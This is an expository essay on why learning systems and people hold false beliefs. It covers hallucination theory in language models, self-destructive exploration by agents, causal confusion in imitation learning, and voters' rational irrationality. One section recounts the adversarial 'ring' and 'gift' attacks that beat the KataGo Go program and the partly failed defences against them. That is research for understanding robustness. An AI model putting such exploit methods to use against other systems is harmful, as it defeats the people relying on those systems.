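The reasoning depends on an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in her net. Turing's method estimates a 20 in 100 chance that her next butterfly will belong to a species she hasn't caught. The share of facts that appear only once in a model's training text similarly indicates how much the text leaves out. Suppose a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, and the model states birthdays for as wide a range of people as the text's writers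 do. Then about a fifth of its statements will concern people whose birthdays it has never seen, and each guess has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

In the exact version, *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question gets an answer only once, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

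The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. A weak form of calibration is enough for the theorem, and Kalai and colleagues argue that training a model to predict text tends to produce it. If *s* is 0.2, *m* is 364 and δ is zero, the guaranteed error rate is just under 8 per cent for a million training examples and 18 per cent for 100 million.

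The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the right answers are random and independent of one another, and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect the mistakes in real text to increase hallucination. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases but worsened calibration, as the theorem implies.

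Other researchers question how much such results prove. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without an extra assumption about probabilities, an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala sets no useful limit on the hallucination rate once the training text is large enough. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) responds to a different argument from the theory of computation that models must always hallucinate. It proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make hallucinations as improbable as one likes, though it does not claim that anyone could collect the data.

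Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for models trained just to predict text. A model can avoid them by answering "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. They blame later training and testing for discouraging that answer, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. If tests deducted 9 points for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose almost 9 points on average.

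A model can hallucinate a birthday without holding a false belief about the date. If it gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability, it has represented its ignorance correctly, and it says something false only because it then picks one. Those probabilities contain no error for training on text to correct. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, contrasts one-off details with recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not produce unavoidable errors. That fits Yudkowsky's second premise fairly well, since the faults he expects training to repair are the ones that spoil many different predictions.

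### Exploring until something goes wrong

An agent that acts can look for evidence missing from its data, but the search may destroy the agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that meet a demanding standard of learning. In every environment a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward must approach the best any policy could achieve from its current position.

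They prove that, with probability 1, an agent of this kind eventually brings about any given event or loses all access to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it will never again have a recognizable opportunity with even some small fixed chance of destroying it. They chose that word because a real-world agent could lose such opportunities only by losing much of its power to act. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to nearly the maximum reward forever.

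The proof reverses the construction that trapped AIXI with a prior in which every untried action led to hell. Suppose an agent tries some action *n* times and then gives it up for good. Another possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but one more try there would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop after any fixed number of tries. It therefore keeps trying everything, including actions that might destroy it. If each attempt at an action carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

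A destroyed agent still meets the standard, because no policy could do better from that state. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

Designers don't have to build an agent that settles every such question, and AIXI does not meet that standard. It can stop exploring and keep a false belief, as it did with the two buttons, but Cohen and colleagues think stopping looks reasonable given their result.

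### Learning without the accident

People know without trying it that jumping off a cliff is fatal, and an AI system can also learn about dangers indirectly, such as from other people's records. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93 per cent chance of never having seen a case, while a register of a million children would contain about 71 cases. A language model can read such registers, along with accident reports and histories of expeditions that never came back.

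An agent can also leave the exploring to someone else. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never relies on the mentor's choices. However, it is only as safe as the mentor, and it may never discover the value of something the mentor never tries. Developers can also let a driving system crash in simulation, provided the simulation includes the dangers of real roads.

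People can use theory to estimate how likely an event is even if nobody has recorded one like it. Ćirković and colleagues note that we can't learn from the Earth's own past how likely a passing star is to tear the planet from its orbit, but we can learn it from what we know about the stars near the Sun. The best defense of Yudkowsky's premise is that a learner repeatedly corrects its theory using common events, then uses the theory to correct its beliefs about rare ones.

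Experience can teach people how often a rare event will happen, even if they have never seen it, as long as the event follows from things they have been able to test. Suppose a power station has two cooling pumps, and each fails on 1 day in 1,000. An engineer can learn that from a few years of ordinary records and, if the failures are independent, work out that both pumps will fail on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. But if a flood that would stop both pumps happens on 1 day in 50,000, they will actually fail together on about 21 days in a million, and several decades of pump records would probably contain no sign of the flood risk.

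## How do trained agents acquire superstitions?

A learner can form a false belief from plenty of evidence if something irrelevant keeps happening just before it gets a reward. Behaviour that treats an irrelevant act or cue as a cause of reward is called a *superstition*, in animals and machines as well as people.

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, B. F. Skinner (1948) described putting hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed clear habits. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner explained that if a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when food next arrives. One pigeon began hopping from side to side. When Skinner stopped the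 food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it largely stopped.

A simple program can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it chooses between hopping and turning in proportion to two weights, which both start at 1. Food arrives every round, and the program adds 1 to the weight of whichever move it just made. In the long run, its share of hops is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. One in five such programs will therefore end up making the same useless move at least 90 per cent of the time. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms avoid this by strengthening a move only when the reward is better than expected, so food that arrives every round soon stops strengthening any move.

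Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's experiment and recorded what each bird did in every second between meals. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped or walked along the wall, and these activities varied from bird to bird. Just before the next meal, all four birds that got free food came to peck at the wall that held the feeder.

Skinner's explanation does not fit these results well. For the first few sessions, three of the four birds usually had their heads in the feeder opening when food came. If Skinner were right, this habit should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched after about 450 meals, though it had never pecked in earlier sessions. Pigeons peck at food, and Staddon and Simmelhag argue that expecting food brings out behaviour the species already has. They also suspect that some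 of the more striking rituals Skinner reported were activities from early in the interval between meals, which rarely coincided with food.

Staddon and Simmelhag accept that their account doesn't cover every bird, and Timberlake and Lucas (1985) still listed both explanations as the predominant ones. But behaviour that a species already has can be very hard to correct. Staddon and Simmelhag cite a 1969 experiment in which pigeons kept pecking a lighted key even though each peck turned off the light and made them miss that meal.

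### When false alarms are cheap

Natural selection can favour acting on an association that is usually false. The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko worked out the condition in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (2009). If an event follows a cue with probability *p*, responding to the cue costs *c*, and responding brings a benefit *b* when the event does follow, then selection favours responding when

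*pb* > *c*

Suppose a rustle in the grass means a snake 3 per cent of the time. An animal loses 1 unit of energy by running away and 100 if it is bitten. Over 100 rustles, an animal that always runs loses 100 units, while one that never runs loses 300. Selection favours the one that runs, although 97 of its 100 alarms are false.

This animal need not be wrong about anything, since a 3 per cent chance of a snake is worth running from. But suppose it can't tell rustling grass from rustling trees, and the trees never hide snakes. If it hears 150 rustles from trees and 100 from grass, it loses 250 units by running from them all, which is still less than the 300 it would lose by ignoring them all. Selection then favours an animal that treats wind in the trees as a sign of snakes. With 250 rustles from trees, it would lose 350 units by running and would do better to ignore every rustle.

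### Braking because the brake light is on

In *imitation learning*, a program learns to act by predicting what an expert would do, and it can learn a false cause without receiving any reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A program learns to drive from recordings of a human driver that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the program may learn to brake only when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, but a program that mistakes it for a cause can still make very few errors in training.

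Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings with ten frames a second, in which the driver brakes for 2 seconds in every 20. The brake light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" fails only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is 2 frames in every 200, so it is right 99 per cent of the time. A program that watched the road and got 97 per cent of frames right would look worse. But when a program that follows the rule drives by itself, it starts with the light off and never brakes.

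So an imitator can do worse when it has more information. If the dashboard had been covered, the program would have had to learn from the road. De Haan and his colleagues found this problem in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings. More recordings of the same kind would not solve it, because the light would come on when the driver braked in those too.

In their remedy, the program first learns many policies, each relying on a different set of possible causes. Ten possible causes give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such sets. The program then chooses among the policies by intervening, which means either trying them out in the environment or asking the expert what to do in selected situations. For example, asking about a clear road with the light on is enough to tell the two braking rules apart, because the expert will say to keep going.

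Researchers are still working on causal confusion. *GABRIL* (2025) tries to reduce it by using data on where people look. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) models the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause that both makes the expert brake and turns on the light.

A program that learns what people want can make the same kind of mistake. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a study by Tien and colleagues in which programs learned reward functions for three robot tasks from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. Causal confusion appeared in all three tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons. Developers train chatbots partly on such comparisons. If raters prefer accurate answers, and accurate answers happen to be longer, a system trained on their choices could learn to reward length.

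### Taking one's own choice as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) examines *sequence models*, such as language models, that act by predicting an expert's next action and then taking it. Such a model can mistake its own action for evidence about the task, an error the paper calls a *delusion*.

Suppose a language model learns from records of doctors treating infections, half of them bacterial and half viral. The doctors had laboratory tests, which the records leave out, and gave an antibiotic to 95 per cent of the bacterial patients and 5 per cent of the viral ones. The model now treats a new patient without a test. It gives "antibiotic" a probability of 50 per cent and happens to pick it. This choice is in effect a coin toss and provides no information about the patient's infection. But when the model predicts what comes next, it interprets the prescription as if an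 informed doctor had written it, and so gives the infection a 95 per cent chance of being bacterial.

The delusion also distorts how the model responds to later evidence. Suppose 30 per cent of bacterial patients who take the antibiotic are still ill after two days, compared with 60 per cent of viral patients. If this patient is still ill, the chance that the infection is viral should rise to two-thirds, but the model's estimate is just under 10 per cent.

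Ortega and colleagues propose treating each action as an intervention, so that the model learns about the patient only from what happens after the prescription. Training can produce this behaviour if the model learns at each step what an expert would have done, even when the model did something else. Delusions don't arise when no hidden factor influences both the expert's actions and what the model observes, and Ortega and colleagues expect delusions to do little harm in many practical tasks.

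*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats these delusions and the brake-light mistake as special cases of one problem involving hidden common causes. A language model that later trains on its own attempts should be less prone to delusions, because in the records of those attempts the antibiotic is no longer associated with bacterial infection.

### A blind spot in a champion Go program

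In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search to examine what could follow. Search is measured in *visits* per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

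In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an *adversary*, purely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won by getting it to pass too early. A hand-written rule completely stopped this attack. The next adversary exposed a deeper fault by leading KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, which the adversary then captured.

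Training this adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. It won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and often the estimate fell sharply only one move before it lost the ring. The adversary was not good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

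Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. *Human games*, on the project's website, reports that Pelrine exploited a top KataGo bot on a public server in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine also beat another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. A forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, mentions a mid-level amateur who also reported success with the attack.

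### Why self-play did not correct it

KataGo's author, David Wu, offered an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was *convolutional*, meaning each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggested that it had learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree. Around a ring, though, the network can count the same liberties again, so a ring with 5 liberties might appear to have 10 and look safe when it is in danger. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of what it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

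Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this was broadly right, and he had evidence from editing positions. When he broke the ring but left the group inside it surrounded, KataGo's misjudgment went away. So the ring caused the error, not the surrounded stones that usually came with it.

He estimated that large rings of the dangerous kind occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 games, so the frequency term in the formula for corrective pressure was very low. Ten million games could still include several thousand of these rings, so KataGo probably had some examples to learn from. But they contributed so little to the total loss that learning a more complicated way of counting would hardly have reduced it.

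KataGo probably also lost little from each error, because it trained against a copy of itself. A copy with the same blind spot also rates the ring as safe and is unlikely to attack it. The ring then survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the false estimate. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suspect, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, that playing a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration. The two copies resembled the accusers in Hammurabi's Babylon, who never made the false accusation that would have exposed their mistake about the river.

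### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games began from positions that already contained rings, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat the original adversary in 94 per cent of games, even without search. But when the researchers trained the adversary further against the improved network, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

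Tseng and colleagues tested two other defences. In one, they alternately trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points on the board directly. New adversaries that used rings still beat both programs:

| Program under attack | Its visits per move | Adversary's wins | Reported by |
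|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 1,000,000 | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo trained on rings, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo trained on rings, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo trained on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

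Different adversaries produced these results, so the rise between 2023 and 2024 doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to beat. The defences made attacks harder. For example, one adversary was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the nine-round program. It beat that program in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

The transformer's defeats suggest that passing counts between neighbouring points does not fully explain the problem, though the shortage of rings in self-play still might. In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu wrote that rings vary enormously in size, in what they enclose and in how many liberties each group has, and that too little of what KataGo learns from ordinary fights carries over to them. Tseng and colleagues found that the variations in their adversaries' rings made little difference to a human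 defender.

In item 21, Yudkowsky predicts that training will repair an error in a way that fits readily with whatever else the system has learned. Training KataGo on specific errors repaired them easily, but each repair was much narrower than the mistake. However, KataGo is a small, specialized program, and Tseng and colleagues think that training it on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect it.

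They also found a fault that does not involve rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. An adversary using this attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 network. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the version of the repetition rule. He pointed out that the choice of version makes no difference in more than 99.9 per cent of positions, so the network could ignore it almost everywhere without being wrong.

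KataGo's volunteers released stronger networks in March and April 2026, and the project's site lists more than 95 million training games. But the project rates its networks by playing them against each other, so an error they all share could persist without lowering any network's rating, just as it persisted through self-play.

### When superstitions disappear

A learner can lose a superstition if the cue starts to vary independently of the reward or the right action. Suppose that in 10 per cent of the driving recordings, a faulty brake light goes on and off at random. In those recordings, the rule "brake if the light is on" is right only half the time. Its overall error rises from 1 per cent to

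0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

The program that watches the road is wrong 3 per cent of the time, so it now has the lower error. Training would favour it over the brake-light rule once about 4 per cent of the recordings had a faulty light. But a flexible program might learn to recognize the faulty lights and keep relying on the others, much as KataGo learned to handle some rings but not others.

For Go programs, the variation has to come from opponents that play differently. Tseng and colleagues suggest training methods that build a population of strategies, which might discover the ring attack automatically and remove the weakness through training.

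An agent can also vary the cue itself. Skinner's hopping pigeon eventually got food once a minute whatever it did, so it could have discovered its mistake by standing still for a few minutes, without missing any food.

People often lose superstitions when they learn alone. *Behavior and illusions* describes an experiment in which new participants gradually replaced earlier ones. Superstitious behaviour was brief or declined among people who did the task alone. It lasted longer among those who learned in company, where the first participants had seen a confederate of the researchers perform the behaviour. The short sessions may account for some of this difference. But someone who copies a ritual from the start and never leaves it out cannot see that the reward comes without it.

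## Why do people stay wrong when error costs them nothing?

A useless ritual takes time and effort whenever someone performs it, but a false belief about tariffs or immigration may never have any downside for its holder and can be pleasant to hold. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that people indulge in such beliefs for the same reason they buy more of anything pleasant when it is cheap. He calls this *rational irrationality*.

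### The price of a pleasant error

Economists explain why voters know so little about policy with the idea of *rational ignorance*. Learning about policy takes time, and a single vote is so unlikely to change the result that an informed vote hardly benefits the person who casts it, so it makes sense for voters to stay ignorant.

Caplan argues in his Cato Unbound essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, based on his book of the same name, that ignorance alone doesn't explain how voters behave. People who know they haven't studied a subject should have no firm opinion about it. But many people who have barely looked into immigration are sure it does harm, and they get angry when somebody disagrees. Caplan thinks they are protecting a belief they enjoy, since it feels better to blame foreigners for economic problems than themselves.

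In his model, people trade off beliefs they value for their own sake against material things. The sacrifice a false belief requires is whatever its holder loses by acting on it. Someone who underestimates the dangers of heavy drinking can ruin his life, while someone who underestimates the benefits of immigration will probably live just as he would have if he had known the truth.

Suppose a policy would cost a voter $5,000 if it became law, and his vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the matter. If he wrongly believes that the policy is good and votes for it, his expected loss is

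$5,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.0005

This is a twentieth of a cent. If he would pay even one cent for the pleasure of the belief, it is worth 20 times what it costs him.

If the same man sat on a committee of nine deciding the policy, and each of the other eight members was equally likely to vote either way, they would split four to four with a probability of 70/256, or about 27 per cent. The same mistake would then cost him an expected $1,367. Caplan's model predicts that he would look at the same evidence much more carefully on the committee.

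In a country of 100 million people who would each lose $5,000, the policy would cost $500 billion. Caplan compares this to air pollution, which is barely noticeable when one person causes it and very unpleasant when millions do. If the policy passes, the voter loses his $5,000, but he would almost certainly have lost it whatever he believed, so the loss gives him no personal reason to have thought harder.

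The calculation changes if the voter cares about other people. One ten-millionth of $500 billion is $50,000, so a voter who counted everyone's losses as his own would have a strong reason to check his beliefs. This is awkward for Caplan, who holds that voters mostly support whatever they think is best for society. His critics Bennett and Friedman accused him of contradicting himself. Caplan (2008), in *Reply to My Critics*, answers that people can vote unselfishly while choosing their political beliefs for the psychological benefits. That combination is possible, since many people give to charity out of real concern for others and never check whether the charity does any good.

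### Do voters' errors cancel out?

The economist Donald Wittman defends voters as rational, and Caplan cites his 1995 book *The Myth of Democratic Failure* as a source for the argument that voters' errors cancel out. Suppose 10 per cent of voters know which of two policies is better and the other 90 per cent toss a coin. The better policy will get about 55 per cent of the vote and win, as it would if everyone were well informed. But if the uninformed voters lean 60 to 40 towards the worse policy, the better one gets only 46 per cent and loses.

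So Caplan has to show that voters' errors lean in one direction. His main evidence is a survey in which the American public and professional economists answered the same questions. Of the non-economists, 47 per cent said "too many immigrants" was a major reason the economy wasn't doing better, while 80 per cent of economists said it was not a reason at all. Economists might be biased by their high incomes or their politics, but according to Cato Unbound, adjusting for income, job security, gender and race reduced the gap only mildly. Adjusting for party and ideology made it slightly larger.

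Wittman later questioned whether the gap between economists and the public was as large as Caplan claimed. Caplan replied that this gap was much larger than the one between the far left and the far right of the American public.

Some errors can be identified without relying on economists' judgment. In another survey that Caplan cites, 41 per cent of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two biggest areas of the federal budget, while only 14 per cent named Social Security, the state pension programme. These mistakes clearly don't cancel out, but neither survey shows why people make them. A person who has never heard the case for immigration will give the same answer as one who refuses to listen to it, and only the second fits Caplan's model.

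### Can anyone be irrational on purpose?

Bennett and Friedman also argued that the model makes no sense, because nobody can hold an opinion while thinking it is wrong. In their view mistakes are involuntary, so people can't choose to make more of them when being wrong does them little harm.

Caplan replies that there are many degrees between a deliberate choice and a pure accident. A drunk driver doesn't crash on purpose, but he chose to drink and then to drive, and harsher penalties can persuade people like him to take a taxi. Similarly, people can choose to ignore criticism that upsets them, or to settle a complicated question in a few seconds, without deciding to believe something false.

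It is less clear that voters know how little their errors hurt them. They take the trouble to vote, and most choose between the two candidates who could win, as people would if they thought their votes might decide the election. Caplan answers that this knowledge can be tacit, like a driver's knowledge of when to brake.

Paulson (2023), in *The very idea of rational irrationality*, argues that the behaviour Caplan describes is *reflectively unstable*. If it were rational, a voter should be able to read Caplan's theory, agree with it, and keep believing the falsehood for the reasons the theory gives. Paulson argues that this can't happen.

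Paulson compares believing that a policy is best to a version of Gregory Kavka's "toxin puzzle". A scientist with a reliable detector of intentions offers you $100 to intend to jump out of a third-storey window. You don't have to jump to get the money. But intending to jump means deciding to jump, and you have no good reason to decide that. Paulson thinks the belief similarly commits a voter to the policy, and if the policy would hurt him, the commitment is irrational even though it feels good.

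The cases differ because people who intend to jump usually do, while one person's opinion almost never changes a law. Paulson replies that the intention is irrational because of the commitment, not because of the chance of hitting the ground.

Manor (2025), in *Rational irrationality*, defends Caplan by pointing to two differences between voting and the puzzle. First, how far a belief commits someone to acting depends partly on whether they can carry out the action. For example, a person at a window can jump, but a voter can't enact a tariff. Second, people form political beliefs by a different process from their other beliefs. Manor uses Herbert Simon's idea of *bounded rationality*, which concerns how people decide with limited information and mental capacity, to explain how someone can be sensible in most of life and systematically biased about politics.

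This dispute is mostly about whether to call such voters rational. Paulson accepts that learning about policy can take more effort than it is worth, which can leave people mistaken, but he regards their errors as an unfortunate by-product rather than a rational choice. On either account, the voter who loses a twentieth of a cent has almost no incentive to find out that he is wrong.

### One table with two labels

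Besides giving comfort, some false beliefs mark their holder as a member of a group, and a person who gives one up may lose friends. *Identity-protective cognition* is motivated reasoning that defends such beliefs. It fits Caplan's model well, since a mistaken view about gun laws does an individual almost no harm, while disagreeing with everyone at church or at work could do a good deal.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that people who reason better do this more. If they were right, greater ability could make some false beliefs harder to correct, which would seriously undermine the idea that capable people get their facts right.

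They gave about 1,100 American adults a test of *numeracy*, the ability and inclination to use numbers, and then showed each of them the results of an invented study. Some people saw a study of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Patients were more likely to recover without the cream. Of the 298 who used it, 223 (74.8 per cent) got better, compared with 107 (83.6 per cent) of the 128 who didn't. The cream looks effective at first because far more patients recovered with it than without it, but far more patients also used it. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* describes comparing only 223 with 107 as a common error.

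Other participants saw the same four numbers with different labels. The rows stood for cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns for whether crime had gone down or up. Kahan and colleagues also swapped the column headings for half the participants in each group, so the right answer for one half was that the cream or the ban worked, and for the other half that it made things worse.

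Only 41 per cent of answers to the problem were correct, fewer than people would get by tossing a coin. With the skin-cream labels, numerate people did substantially better than the rest, and politics made no difference. With the gun-control labels, they still did well when the right answer suited their side, but their advantage disappeared when it didn't. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans therefore disagreed most about the table when they were good with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively to reach the answer their group prefers, which researchers call *motivated numeracy*.

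### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman failed to replicate the result in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017). Their participants favoured answers that fitted their politics, but the numerate ones were no more biased than the others. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, numerate people were more likely than others to pick a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs.

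The experiment had only 55 participants, almost all of them liberal. In emails that appear in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate*, Kahan complained that the sample was too small and uniform to test his finding, and that the design differed from his. Sloman agreed that "conceptual replication", meaning a test of the same idea by a somewhat different method, would have been a better description. But he stood by the report, because each participant had done more tasks than in Kahan's study and the results showed a systematic pattern in the opposite direction. Kahan seems right about the sample, since an experiment with so few conservatives could hardly show whether numeracy makes liberals and conservatives disagree more. Kahan and Peters then repeated the original study with 1,596 people and got the same result, though a successful replication by an independent team would have been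 more convincing.

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, used the same numbers to describe a strict immigration policy meant to reduce radicalization. Of their 746 participants, most of them British, 43 per cent answered correctly. Political outlook affected which answers people got right, but the effect was no stronger among people who were better with numbers. The team ran out of money before recruiting the 1,600 people it had planned for, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Unlike Kahan's participants, all of these people had spent ten minutes researching the topic online beforehand.

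A larger study by Persson and colleagues, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), didn't settle the matter. Some reviewers count it as a failure to replicate and others as a mixed result. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports a study of 1,114 people with questions about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every version, so there was no political bias in that study for numeracy to increase.

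Kahan and Peters had suggested that replications failed because they used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit. To address this, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original study, from a panel designed to represent the American population. One of the original authors confirmed in advance that the panel was representative enough. The table used the original numbers, and each participant saw it applied to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

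People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their political side. But the same increase in numeracy raised accuracy almost equally in both cases, by 11.1 points when the right answer was welcome and 11.0 when it was unwelcome. On gun control, Kahan's original topic, the political bias was about 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 among the more numerate half. This reverses Kahan's pattern, although the difference between the halves could be due to chance. Only the tax question showed anything like his original result, and that could also be due to chance.

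Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had replicated the original finding, in Australia, six that had failed to, and three that had mixed results. The claim that ability makes this bias worse is therefore poorly supported. Stagnaro and colleagues' own results don't suggest that ability eliminates the bias either, since numerate people were more accurate across the five topics but about as biased as everyone else.

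### Does the effect need a motive?

Even if Kahan's result had held up, it might not have shown that people reason towards the answer they want. Kathrin Glüer and Levi Spectre raise this doubt in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* and call the science "hardly settled". A person's political identity usually comes with beliefs about the facts, so people may have been reasoning towards the answer they expected rather than the one they wanted.

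Suppose a numerate woman expects handgun bans to reduce crime. She sees in a table that crime fell in 223 cities with a ban. She expected this, so she gives the quick answer, that the ban reduced crime, and gets it wrong. If the headings are swapped, the quick answer is that the ban increased crime. This surprises her, so she works out the percentages and gets it right. As in the original experiment, her skill helps only when the right answer fits her politics. But she would have done the same if she had no stake in the matter, because she checks the quick answer only when it surprises her. A less numerate person would get both tables wrong, because checking wouldn't help him.

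Relying on expectations can even be reasonable. Suppose a man is 90 per cent sure that bans reduce crime, and thinks that studies of the subject point in the right direction 80 per cent of the time. Before he looks at the table, he should give a 74 per cent chance that it shows a reduction. Now suppose he reads it as showing an increase, but knows that he misreads such tables 30 per cent of the time. By the rules of probability, there is still a 55 per cent chance that the table shows a reduction:

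(0.74 × 0.3) / (0.74 × 0.3 + 0.26 × 0.7) ≈ 0.55

A man who is sure that bans work should doubt his own reading of a table that seems to show they don't, while a man who is equally sure that bans don't work should trust the same reading. The two will disagree about what the table shows, though neither is protecting anything.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by asking people about their views on the topic before showing them the table. People did about 6 points better when the right answer matched what they already believed. After allowing for prior beliefs, they still did about 8 points better when the right answer matched their political identity. This suggests that something besides prior belief is involved, which the researchers take as support for some form of motivated processing. However, if their questions measured prior beliefs only roughly, some of the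 effect of those beliefs would show up as an effect of identity.

### What a small payment reveals

Caplan's model predicts that people will be more accurate when they have more to lose from being wrong, and researchers can test this by paying for right answers. In surveys, supporters of the president's party often rate the economy more highly than opponents do. The two groups might sincerely disagree, or people might know roughly what has happened and choose the answer that makes their party look good. Researchers call the second possibility *partisan cheerleading*.

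In two experiments published in 2015, Bullock and colleagues offered some people money for correct answers to factual questions about politics. The payments reduced the gaps between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 55 per cent in one experiment and 60 per cent in the other. A 20-point gap, for example, would shrink to about 9 or 8 points. Caplan quotes these results in a blog post also called *The Myth of the Rational Voter*.

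In the second experiment, some people were paid both for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know, and the partisan gap among them was about 80 per cent smaller than among people who were paid nothing. A reward for correct answers alone does little to stop someone who is guessing from picking the answer that flatters his party. If he has no idea which of five answers is right, each one gives him a 20 per cent chance of winning a dollar, so he loses nothing by choosing the flattering one. If "don't know" pays 33 cents, that choice costs him 13 cents on average.

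In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested whether partisan differences in reports about the economy come from cheerleading, in which people give answers that suit their party even when they have less flattering information or could work it out. Incentives for accuracy reduced the bias.

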